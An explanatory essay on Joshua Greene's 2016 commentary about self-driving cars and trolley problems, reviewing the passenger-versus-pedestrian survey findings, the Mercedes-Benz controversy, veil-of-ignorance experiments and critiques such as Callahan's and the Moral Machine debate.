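# Joshua Greene's "Our Driverless Dilemma" and the dispute over trolley problems for self-driving cars

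## What did Greene argue in "Our Driverless Dilemma"?

"Our Driverless Dilemma," subtitled "When Should Your Car be Willing to Kill You?", is a two-page commentary on the ethics of self-driving cars. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard University, published it in the journal *Science* in June 2016. He opens with the case of a self-driving car heading for five pedestrians. The car can either continue and kill them or swerve into a concrete wall and kill its passenger.

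The commentary accompanied a research paper in the same issue by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who had asked nearly 2,000 Americans about cases like this one. People generally approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they would rather ride in cars that protect their passengers. Greene concluded more broadly that getting a car to follow a moral rule is easier than working out which rule people want, because their values are not yet clear or consistent enough to build into a machine.

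### Where the case comes from

Greene's car is a later version of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which saving several people means someone else dies. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in a 1967 essay on abortion. She described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one man is working. Foot wanted to know why it seems right for the driver to steer towards the one man, but plainly wrong for a judge to frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later named the problem and added the versions that psychologists most often use.

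Greene described two trolley problems in *AI Ethics, the Trolley Problem, and a Twitter Ghost Story* (2017), a Future of Life Institute podcast with Rahwan. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people, and you can hit a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person (or a person wearing a very large backpack) off a bridge into its path. Most people say it is all right to hit the switch but wrong to push, though both acts kill one person to save five.

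Greene calls the five-for-one answer "utilitarian", meaning that it has the best overall consequences. In the debate over cars, the word has a narrower sense than in moral theory, where utilitarianism covers much more than counting deaths. A utilitarian car is programmed to minimise casualties, even if its own passenger dies, while a self-protective car puts its passengers' safety before everyone else's.

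Greene mostly studies how people arrive at their answers to trolley cases, rather than which answers are correct. The presenters of Radiolab (2017), a public radio programme, described how he had scanned people's brains while they decided, for instance, whether they would kill their own crying baby to save a village in hiding. He has also varied the means of killing in the footbridge case, so that a switch opens a trapdoor under the person, or the push comes from a pole instead of hands. People are still reluctant to push with the pole. By 2016, Greene had spent well over a decade studying moral judgements that change while the number of deaths stays the same. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had similarly found that people judged the same car differently once they imagined riding in it, which probably made Greene an obvious person to ask for a comment.

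### The steps of the argument

Greene accepts that a car will seldom have to "choose" between its passenger and a group of pedestrians, but he argues that once millions of self-driving cars are on the road, an event that is improbable for any one car will probably happen to some of them. If, hypothetically, one car in ten million faced such a case each year, a fleet the size of America's, which the Los Angeles Times' *Ethical dilemma on four wheels* (2016) put at roughly 250 million vehicles, would face about 25 a year. The real rate could be far lower or higher. The surveys measured attitudes and provide no evidence about how often such cases would occur, so this step rests on Greene's reasoning alone.

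*Trolley problem, again* (2016), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, lists the options Greene considers for what the car should do in such a case: minimise deaths, save the person in the car, or simply try to avoid a crash, whatever happens. Greene expects critics to attack the makers of utilitarian cars for their "willingness to kill their own passengers", and the makers of self-protective cars for "devaluing the lives of others" and accepting additional deaths.

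The surveys did not test this forecast about public criticism, but they do make it plausible, because the same people hold both of the attitudes that would prompt the criticism. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan drew a different conclusion from their data, about the market. They described a social dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. They wrote that if both kinds of car were on sale, few people would be willing to ride in the utilitarian kind, even though they would like others to. They also worried that a law requiring utilitarian cars could delay the whole technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

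Greene thinks the conflict might ease with time. Today people own and love their cars, and the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that being killed by one's own car "may feel like a personal betrayal". If people come to think of cars as parts of a transport system, they might prefer whichever system is safest overall. The surveys recorded opinions in 2015, so they could not show whether this will happen.

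The third option is for carmakers to program a car to avoid collisions without considering who dies when it can't. Greene argued that declining to choose is also a choice. "You can't not answer the question," he said in the 2017 podcast. He compared the carmaker to a human driver. Every driver decides how much weight to give their own safety, other people's safety and getting there on time, and a driver who would rather not think about it still sets those weights by the way they drive. Similarly, the way designers program a car will affect who gets hurt, whether or not they had an outcome in mind.

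Greene argues that a carmaker that refuses to rank lives has still made a choice. The argument is strong if the claim is only that some outcome will follow and that designers can foresee this. It does not show that leaving the outcome to chance is morally the same as picking a victim. Many people think the two are different, and Foot's comparison of the tram driver and the judge was about a similar question. The carmaker's refusal may still be a defensible choice.

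Greene writes that software engineers, unlike politicians, philosophers and "opinionated uncles", "don't have the luxury of ...". They can't just say that a car ought to respect people's rights. They need a theory, or a set of "training criteria", that is "sufficiently precise to determine exactly which rights people have", what virtue requires and which trade-offs are just. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan quoted this passage in The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars* and doubted that philosophers could meet its demand.

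The phrase "training criteria" matters because developers do not write out every rule that a self-driving car follows. Much of a car's behaviour can come from training, in which developers score what the system does and adjust it until the scores improve. Greene's demand also applies to training, since someone has to decide what earns a good score. In this debate, a moral algorithm is the rule or trained behaviour that determines how a machine distributes harm or risk among people. "Minimise casualties" is about the easiest such rule to write down exactly, but people in the surveys did not want it in their own car.

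Greene therefore concludes that the problem is more philosophical than technical. He writes that before anyone can put human values into machines, "we have to figure out how to make our values clear ..." (quoted in Science News, *Moral dilemma could put brakes on driverless cars*).

The word "consistent" goes a little beyond the survey results. The surveys showed a gap between what people call moral and what they want to buy, but it takes a further argument to show that their values contradict each other. Someone who wants other people to ride in utilitarian cars while riding in a self-protective one is being selfish but not incoherent, just as people who think everyone should pay their taxes may also hope to pay less themselves.

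One can also question whether society must settle the philosophy first. Kurt Gray, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Science News that people have always endorsed conflicting values, depending on whether they look at a situation from outside or have their own life at stake, and that workable compromises are still possible. Gray gave the example of a world in which every self-driving car protects its passengers. Pedestrians would be worse off on rare occasions, but there would be no speeding, drunk driving or texting at the wheel, and accidents would still fall. If Gray is right, society could get most of the benefit without resolving the philosophical question. But this compromise is still a moral algorithm, and someone would have to justify it to pedestrians.

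### How Greene restated it in 2017

In late May 2017 Greene spoke before a live audience at Stanford University on the public radio show Philosophy Talk, in an episode called *Driverless Cars at the Moral Crossroads* (2017). According to the programme's summary, he said that in neuroscientific terms moral decisions are just like any other decisions, so programming them is as easy as commanding a computer to turn left or right. This is a blunter version of the "more philosophical than technical" claim, and probably too blunt, since a car has to recognise a pedestrian before it can apply any rule about pedestrians. When audience members raised awkward cases, Greene replied that any driverless technology will need some quantified, programmed moral system, and that the challenge is deciding how to set it up. A lawyer in the audience observed that insurers and product designers already put numbers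 on moral questions every day.

Greene took the argument further in the podcast with Rahwan that October. Rahwan asked listeners to imagine driving with a large truck in the next lane. You edge away without thinking, and if there is a cyclist on your other side, you make yourself a little safer and the cyclist a little less safe. Drivers make such adjustments millions of times a day. Greene took up the example and agreed that starkly trolley-like cases may not come up often, but said that cars will constantly be doing things that involve value judgements "of some kind".

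So the argument depends less on rare crashes becoming likely. The cyclist example also needs a different kind of exact answer from the concrete wall case, where the car either swerves or doesn't. With the cyclist, the answer is a matter of degree. Greene described being stuck behind a slow bicycle, with oncoming traffic at various distances in the other lane. Few people would wait ten minutes before pulling out, and presumably few would pass in a way that seriously endangers the cyclist's life. Between those extremes, "Give priority to the cyclist" is not precise enough, because the car's programming has to specify *how much* priority the cyclist gets relative to everything else that matters on the road.

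Greene also explained why people can leave all this vague when humans are driving. Society can warn human drivers that they will be in trouble if they hurt somebody, and rely on a very long biological and cultural evolution to do a "not great but good enough" job. No one can threaten a car, but Rahwan passed on economists' suggestion that product liability law could put the threat on the manufacturer instead. Greene replied that manufacturers with every incentive to be safe "still have to program or train the car", and so face the same question.

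### The Mercedes-Benz remark

Greene's forecast about manufacturers was first tested within four months, when the magazine *Car and Driver* reported that Mercedes-Benz's future self-driving cars would put their own occupants first. The car-news site Motor Authority dates the report to 7 October 2016. Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance systems and active safety, had told the magazine at the Paris Motor Show that if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, a report for *Fortune*, also gave von Hugo's reasoning. He argued that crashes are chaotic and that, even if you sacrifice the car to spare the people outside it, you don't know what happens to them after that, so you save the people you know you can save.

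Mercedes was quickly criticised. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, complained that people who could afford the car could put their safety above everyone else's "by writing a check". The car website Jalopnik said in *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* that the policy would sound "almost monstrous", partly because most people picture the owner of a Mercedes as rich and the pedestrian as poorer. This is close to what Greene had predicted for makers of self-protective cars. Resentment of wealth added to the criticism, though, and a maker of cheap cars might have faced less of it.

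Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, then issued a correction, which Jalopnik printed in full. Daimler said that the press had misquoted its statement, that no programmer or machine has the right to "weigh the value of human lives", and that it had never decided in favour of the people inside the car. It added that deciding for one person and against another was illegal in Germany. Michael Taylor, the journalist who had interviewed von Hugo, repeated the quotation on Radiolab a year later. Greene told the same programme that von Hugo had walked the remark back by explaining that passengers are easier to protect. This isn't quite right, because Morris had reported that explanation as part of the original interview, before the correction came out, and Daimler then disowned the preference for passengers altogether.

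The episode tests only half of the forecast, since Mercedes had not offered anyone a utilitarian car. Jalopnik guessed that a utilitarian car would have fared no better, because nobody would buy a car that would not act to save their life, and concluded that carmakers can only sidestep the question. Von Hugo had also tried that in the same interview, saying that 99 percent of the engineering work goes into preventing such situations. Daimler likewise said officially that its cars would follow a "risk-avoiding operating strategy" and stay out of dilemmas. Greene's argument implies that this is still an answer, because such a strategy has to set how close the car passes to the cyclist and what it does when avoidance fails. Daimler did not say what those settings would be. It called for a broad international discussion of the law and the ethics, and promised to build whatever turned out to be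 legal and "socially acceptable".

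## What did the surveys find, and how far can they be trusted?

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States between June and November 2015. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid each participant 25 cents. Participants read about a self-driving car that could no longer avoid killing someone, then answered questions about what it should do and, in some of the studies, whether they would buy it. Each survey ended with an easy question, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded the roughly 10% of participants who got it wrong.

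### Approving of one car and buying the other

In the first study, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Their median guess at how carmakers would actually program cars was 70, so they were not worried that cars would be too ready to sacrifice passengers.

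The second study, with 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved and was strong when it was five or more.

The third study (259 people) added a second person to the car. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which put the questions to language models instead of people, gives a version of the scenario in which you and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can either hit them or swerve through a barrier into the river, killing you both. People in the third study approved less of the sacrifice when they imagined a relative beside them, but their average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66).

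The same people then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for the utilitarian one. Since 50 is the middle of the scale, even the preferred car drew only moderate interest. According to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper for students, people were also more likely to buy the protective car if they imagined a family member on board.

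The fourth study tested whether people dislike sacrifice in general or only their own. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among different algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy a car with it. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for cars they would buy themselves, so participants seem to have objected to being the one who dies.

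### Why the authors call this a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because the answers suggest a temptation to free-ride on other people's good behaviour. An illustration with invented numbers shows how the temptation works. Suppose that a million people each ride alone in a self-driving car, and that they all spend equal time on foot. Over some period, 1,000 of the cars get into an emergency with one passenger against ten pedestrians. If every car is utilitarian, 1,000 passengers die. If every car is self-protective, 10,000 pedestrians die. Your own chance of dying depends on your car and on everyone else's:

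| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Your car is utilitarian** | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in 1,000 |
| **Your car is self-protective** | close to 0 | 10 in 1,000 |

Switching to a self-protective car cuts your own risk by 1 in 1,000, whatever other people do. It also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance that your car will kill ten people who would otherwise have lived, but those people bear that risk. If everyone switches for this reason, everyone faces a risk of 10 in 1,000, ten times what it would be if all the cars were utilitarian.

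The example depends on everyone walking as well as riding. Someone who never walks is safest if all cars are self-protective, and so has a conflict of interest with pedestrians rather than a social dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues write that people tend to agree that everyone would be better off with utilitarian cars. But they asked about morality, other people's cars and buying, and none of the six studies, as they describe them, asked directly whether people thought they would be safer themselves.

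### Could a law cost lives?

Governments often deal with social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as when schools require vaccinations. The last two studies tested whether people would accept a similar requirement for self-driving cars.

In the fifth study, 376 people considered cases in which a human driver could sacrifice their own life, or an algorithm could sacrifice its passenger, to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as about equally moral whether a driver or an algorithm made it, with a median of 70. They were more willing to see the law enforce the sacrifice on algorithms than on human drivers, but average support for this stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest for algorithms that saved ten lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

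The sixth study asked 393 people to imagine riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. Even when they imagined riding alone, support for government enforcement was only 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

This drop is why Bonnefon and colleagues feared that a utilitarian law could cause more deaths through delay than it prevented, and a rough calculation shows that the fear is plausible. At the hypothetical rate of 25 dilemmas a year across the American fleet, each setting one passenger against ten pedestrians, utilitarian cars would save 225 more lives a year than self-protective ones. In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, according to the introduction of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021). If a full switch to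 self-driving cars halved that number, delaying the switch by one week would result in about 350 more deaths. If the dilemmas were rarer, an even shorter delay would cancel out the benefit of the law.

The predicted delay in adoption is the weak point, because a drop from 59 to 21 on a survey slider does not predict sales. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had surveyed people when the issue was very new and that the gap might not last. The study also had no version in which the law required *self-protective* cars, so some of the 38-point gap could come from a dislike of any government rules about cars.

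### Which seat the question puts you in

A year after the surveys came out, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) argued in a short commentary, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, that the wording had produced the result. They thought the stories left people uncertain by giving only part of the information, so that respondents had to infer the rest. Some stories told people to imagine themselves as the passenger, and respondents might not have noticed that anyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian. They also recommended asking people how willing they would be for others to buy each car, but this complaint seems weaker, since the fourth study had asked something very similar.

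Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, who had co-written the commentary, later tested its main idea in *Autonomous Vehicles*. They gave 300 people the one-against-ten story and a budget of £50,000 to divide between a car that swerves and a car that stays on course. Half read that the person in the story was the passenger, and the other half read that the person could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In each half, the person was either "you" or a stranger called Sam.

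People who read that they were the passenger valued the utilitarian car at £10,040 less than the self-protective one, even though they rated the utilitarian car as slightly more moral. The same gap appeared in 2016, with a different measure. People who read that they could be either valued the utilitarian car at £30,027 more. A second experiment with another 300 people gave similar figures (£5,973 less and £28,360 more).

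That is a very large effect for a small change of wording, and it shows that the reported preference isn't fixed. But I doubt it removes the social dilemma, because the new question resembles a vote on a rule for all cars. In the table above, your risk on foot depends on what other people ride in, not on your own choice of car. A buyer who fully understands that they are also a pedestrian still gains by riding in a self-protective car.

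Mayer and colleagues, psychologists in Düsseldorf, ran four experiments with between 312 and 388 people each. They told participants that they were the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and asked what the car should do. People in the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. The two roles still differed when ten lives were at stake against one. But people's answers also depended on the number of lives at stake. In a sample from an online research panel, even most people in the passenger's role thought the car should sacrifice them to save two or more pedestrians.

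The German and American results differ when one passenger's life is weighed against one pedestrian's. Most German participants preferred to save the pedestrian (except, in one experiment, those in the passenger's role), whereas only 23% of the Americans approved of sacrificing the passenger. Approval rises with the number of lives saved in both sets of results, but its level evidently varies with the country or how the question is asked.

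Mayer and colleagues also tested whether people were just giving answers that made them look noble. They asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should save the pedestrian by killing the passengers. The others read a statement that it should, paired with a statement about their own month of birth, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. This hid each person's answer, but the researchers could calculate the share for the whole group because they knew how common the birth months were. The selfish answer got 41.0% in the first group and 40.1% in the second.

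These results are good evidence that people in surveys mean what they say about self-sacrifice. But the experiments tested pedestrians' judgments of what a car should do, and no participant had to decide which car to buy.

### Injuries that might not happen

Death is certain in all of these stories, but it seldom is in real crashes. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) replaced certain death with a stated chance of serious injury or death. Participants programmed a simulated car that could hit a wall, putting its driver at risk, or drive on into five pedestrians.

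In an experiment with 276 people, researchers set the driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk separately at 10%, 50% or 90%. People were more willing to hit the wall when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. Another 111 people could name the level of risk to the pedestrians at which their car should switch to hitting the wall. They set this level higher when the driver's risk was higher, but on average it stayed below the driver's risk.

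With five pedestrians at risk, a car that minimised expected injuries would hit the wall once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's, or 10% if the driver's risk was 50%. People who want the car to hit the wall at a pedestrian risk below the driver's can therefore still be giving the driver more weight than anyone else. Most people seem to want something between the two kinds of car that the 2016 surveys offered them.

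De Melo and colleagues also tested the free-riding logic by telling 200 people what earlier participants had supposedly chosen. People hit the wall more often when they believed that others did. Many chose the wall even when told that the others had chosen selfishly, although a purely self-interested player would never do so. No one was at any real risk, and the "other drivers" were a computer script.

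### Do the dilemmas matter to buyers?

Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 Americans to divide 100 points among ten problems that self-driving cars would have to overcome before the respondents would consider adopting one. The choice between harming the passenger and harming a pedestrian received the most points, with 13.8, compared with 12.1 for bad weather and 11.4 for recognising objects. In a second survey, 672 Canadian students also rated the dilemma the greatest risk.

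I would not rely much on the ranking. An even split would have given every problem ten points, so the lead is small. More importantly, participants first read about each problem and answered comprehension questions on it, and 85.5% of the Americans had not seen such dilemmas in earlier studies. For many of them, the survey may have created the worry it measured. It shows that people take the dilemma seriously once someone explains it, but not that they had it in mind when they thought about buying a car.

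Gill's follow-up questions are more useful. People were more likely to want passengers protected when the car was for their own use than when the question was about cars in general, which repeats the 2016 pattern. Gill then tried to close this gap by telling people that most others had not chosen to protect passengers, making "no priority" the default setting, and making each person's choice visible to others, but none of these worked. De Melo and colleagues had shifted choices with information about other people, but after each round they also showed participants what the other drivers had done, which may be more persuasive than a single sentence.

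The most enthusiastic quarter of Gill's sample, who were more often young and male, showed no such gap. They wanted passengers protected in other people's cars as well as their own. If the first customers are like them, a utilitarian law would put off the people the industry needs first.

### When the cars are taxis

Recent researchers have mostly built on the 2016 result instead of repeating it. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) takes the gap as established and considers whether cars could choose at random between sacrificing and protecting their users, which would leave each passenger some chance of survival. *Causes of Social Dilemma*, which compares American and Japanese respondents, is closer to a replication. The Japanese respondents who usually ride with their families would not buy casualty-minimising cars, much as in the third study.

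No published survey appears to have put these dilemmas to people who have ridden in driverless taxis. Such people are still hard to find in a national sample. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 would have included only about 250 riders (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 people in February and March and put the share of riders at roughly one in fourteen.

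In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. Riding may make people more comfortable, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride. Either way, answers from 2015, when hardly anyone had been in such a car, are a poor guide to how riders feel now.

The shift to taxis also means that the medians of 19 and 50 for willingness to buy can't predict how many people will ride. Passengers choose a company, a price and a waiting time, but not whether the car is utilitarian or self-protective. A busy taxi service therefore doesn't show that its passengers accept its moral algorithm, which they may know nothing about.

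People's buying preferences do show what passengers might object to if a company announced a utilitarian policy. Greene hoped people would object less once they no longer owned their cars. In Gill's survey, one group imagined renting the car instead of buying it, and they wanted protection just as much as the buyers did. This is only a partial test of Greene's hope, because renting a car for yourself is not quite the same as taking a taxi for ten minutes.

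With taxis, the company that runs the fleet chooses the algorithm instead of the passenger. A company that ran every car in a city would choose between the 1,000 deaths and the 10,000 in the example, and its customers would also be the people crossing the street. But competing companies would again be tempted to win passengers by promising to protect them first.

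## Can people agree on the values a car should follow?

Greene wanted exact values before anyone programmed a car, and he looked to moral philosophers to help supply them. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who co-founded the bioethics institute The Hastings Center, replied in an essay for the center in the summer of 2016, "I confess up front that I don't think we can do it." He argued that ethics is rarely exact, that the relevant facts will keep changing, and that drivers, manufacturers, buyers and insurers all have different interests.

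Callahan expected these groups to bargain instead. Drivers won't buy cars that feel dangerous, so manufacturers will do their best to make safe ones. Insurers unsure of the risks will charge high premiums, which will put off buyers and hurt manufacturers. Regulators will look hard for defects and won't let companies trade safety for sales. He thought this would be "messy and contentious, and there will be no algorithms", but that the interests overlap enough for people to reach sensible agreements through "available democratic means". His main condition was honesty, and he suspected Tesla of keeping quiet about a man's recent death in one of its cars, which had failed to detect a truck.

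### Does bargaining avoid a moral algorithm?

Callahan seems to have meant that nobody would derive an exact formula from a moral theory, and he was probably right. But a car's programming and training will distribute risk somehow, so every self-driving car still has a moral algorithm. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine one car whose accidents kill one passenger for every two pedestrians, and another whose accidents kill one passenger for every seven. If the two cars are about equally safe overall, the second puts more of the risk on pedestrians, even if no engineer wrote a rule about them.

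Regulators have dealt with this kind of trade-off before. Many banned bull bars, the heavy metal grilles on the front of some cars, because the bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. The bans were roughly the settlement Callahan had in mind, and they changed how cars distribute harm without anyone first agreeing on a theory of rights. So bargaining produces a moral algorithm, though possibly one that nobody examines as a whole.

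Callahan's list of bargainers leaves out pedestrians. They don't buy or insure the car, so they depend on regulators. But the regulators he describes look for defects, and a car that protects its passengers by putting other people at risk may not have any.

One reader commented under Callahan's essay that manufacturers could sell moral "options", such as protecting your family at all costs or minimising deaths. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, discuss a similar "personal ethics setting". They also discuss an objection from game theory, that most people would choose to protect themselves, which would bring back the social dilemma that a shared rule is supposed to solve.

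### Choosing without knowing who you are

Greene later tried to change the question people ask themselves by using the veil of ignorance, a test of fairness in which you choose a rule without knowing which of the affected people you will be. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous in 1971 as a way to think about how to organise a whole society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, applied it to particular dilemmas in seven experiments with 6,261 people.

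In their self-driving-car dilemma, the car can swerve into a wall and kill its one passenger, or stay on course and kill nine pedestrians. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, then said what they would want the car to do. The instructions, which Martin and colleagues quote, asked for an answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and explained that participants would have a 9 in 10 chance of living if the law made the car swerve, but a 1 in 10 chance if it made the car stay on course.

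After this exercise, participants read the ordinary version of the dilemma, which gave no odds, and made a moral judgment or chose a policy. In the basic design, a comparison group answered only the ordinary version. On that version, people who had done the exercise were more likely to favour saving the larger number.

People also became more willing to push the man off the footbridge after imagining that they could be any of the six people involved. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes an experiment with real money, in which $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. American participants chose the Indian charity more often after the exercise.

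But besides being impartial, the exercise requires people to work with numbers, think about probabilities and imagine themselves in different positions. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) explains how the 2019 team tried to separate impartiality from these other factors in a further car experiment with 735 people. This time the comparison group did an exercise too, but with the odds reversed, so that they imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 1 in 10 chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. They did the same kind of arithmetic and imagined the same roles, but without an equal chance of being each person. When both groups judged the ordinary case, the veil group still gave more utilitarian answers.

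Under the reversed odds, you are probably the passenger and do best when the car stays on course, so the comparison group had just been thinking about why they would want the opposite outcome to the veil group. On its own, this experiment can't show whether the veil made one group more utilitarian or the reversed odds made the other less so. The basic design helps because its comparison group had done no exercise. Huang and colleagues also concluded that the effect isn't due to anchoring, where an earlier number or answer shifts a later one towards it. In 2021 they acknowledged that the arithmetic and the perspective-taking might still contribute to the effect.

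### Is the veil neutral?

If you are equally likely to be any of the people involved, the first answer follows from simple arithmetic. With n pedestrians and one passenger, you have an n in n + 1 chance of living if the car swerves and a 1 in n + 1 chance if it stays on course. Anyone who wants to live will choose to save the larger group whenever there are at least two pedestrians. More surprisingly, people carry this choice over into their moral judgment, though they could easily say that they would want the car to swerve but that it would be wrong.

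The veil of ignorance also has a version without equal odds. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Rawls with the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil had an equal chance of being anyone, and argued that they would choose the best average outcome. Rawls assumed that they didn't know the odds, and argued that they would choose whatever was best for the worst-off person. Rawls's rule doesn't help with the car, because the worst-off person dies whichever way it goes. Greene's experiments used Harsanyi's version, which gives a clear answer.

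This weakens one conclusion of *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman, 2022), that the experiments support consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. The odds in the exercise cover only who lives and who dies. Someone who thinks that *how* people die also matters, as many do in the footbridge case, will say that the exercise left out the point in dispute. The paper puts more weight on its other claim, that the veil is a useful tool for thinking impartially about real problems, and the evidence for that is better.

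The closest thing to evidence of agreement, rather than just a change in survey answers, comes from the 2021 experiments, in which a hospital had one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and participants judged whether the doctor could give it to the younger patient. Older participants tended to oppose this, but they tended to support it after imagining a 50% chance of being either patient. Huang and colleagues found the same thing in a second sample of 1,276 people. The veil brought together two groups whose interests conflicted. An equivalent experiment on cars would compare people who mostly ride with people who mostly walk.

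Participants in these experiments didn't have to persuade anyone else. Greene told Suttie that they had reasoned privately and that he hoped the method would be more powerful in groups. Its effect could also wear off. When Bruno and colleagues gave people more information step by step, the veil affected their answers, but the effect seemed to depend on the order of the information. People were also less utilitarian when they were personally involved, as car buyers are.

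### Why does hiding people's role change their answers?

Martin and colleagues agree that people give more utilitarian answers when they don't know their role, but they disagree with Greene's team about why. In the 2019 materials, swerving was both the utilitarian choice and by far the safer one for someone who could be any of the ten people. The instructions also told participants to be selfish. Martin and colleagues therefore think the experiment may have measured caution about risk.

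As in their criticism of the 2016 surveys, they think people give selfish answers when they read a story told only from the passenger's side. People who could be in either role also strongly preferred the utilitarian car when the story was about the stranger, Sam, whose death would be no personal loss to them. They valued the utilitarian car at £32,813 more than the self-protective one. In a third experiment, people rated how morally appropriate each car was on a ten-point scale. When they imagined themselves and a relative only as passengers, they rated the self-protective car 1.20 points higher, but when they could be in either role, they rated the utilitarian car 3.83 points higher.

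The stranger result is good evidence that selfish caution isn't the only explanation. Martin and colleagues also describe their test as a new kind of veil, with a 50% chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the story they quote doesn't give any odds. It says only that you could be the sole passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. Readers might take that as 50–50, in which case your chance of dying is the same whatever the car does. They might equally assume a 1 in 11 chance of being each person, which again makes swerving safer for you. Stating the odds would have helped to separate the two explanations.

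The difference matters if anyone wants to use the veil to build support for a law. If people are only hedging against their own risk, they may change their minds once they know that they will mostly be in the car. If their judgment changes because they see both sides, the change is more likely to last.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which they preferred. It recorded their preferences without trying to make them more impartial. In *Moral Machine*, Rahwan presents the project as a way to help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars. By the time Edmond Awad, Rahwan and their colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, visitors from 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million decisions.

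Participants in most places preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. The preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American ones. Participants volunteered, so they weren't a representative sample of any country.

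The format also forced people to discriminate. *Life and death decisions*, a reply in *Nature*, objected that asking whether a car should kill men or women can't reveal whether people would rather it ignored gender. The critics surveyed quasi-representative samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, and most of those given the option of treating the two groups equally took it. The preference for saving children over the elderly may therefore show only that people choose children when they are forced to choose.

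The British philosopher John Harris objected to the whole project in a 2019 University of Oxford talk, *The moral status of so-called moral machines*. He argued that a preference about a moral question isn't a moral judgment, which needs reasons, and that counting votes can't settle ethics any more than it can settle the shape of the earth. He especially disliked a case in which the car must kill either its three passengers or three old people who are crossing against the signal. In his view, a majority preference for killing the jaywalkers doesn't give anyone permission to kill them.

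Harris also appealed to the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to save themselves. The case established that necessity is no defence to murder, and Harris thought that programming a car to kill a bystander to save others would conflict with the same principle. The comparison is imperfect, because the sailors picked out a particular boy, while a programmer sets a policy before anyone knows who will be on the road. Harris himself mentioned a later case in which the Court of Appeal gave surgeons the permission they needed to separate conjoined twins, even though the weaker twin would die.

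Harris was responding to a claim in the *Nature* paper that the work of ethicists would be useless if citizens disagreed with it and refused to use the cars. Bonnefon and colleagues develop this claim in their chapter and call the problem the "ethical opt-out". If people dislike a machine's ethics, they won't use it, and any lives it could have saved are lost. Policymakers therefore need to know what people will accept, whether they plan to follow those views or change them. Bonnefon and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about which is better.

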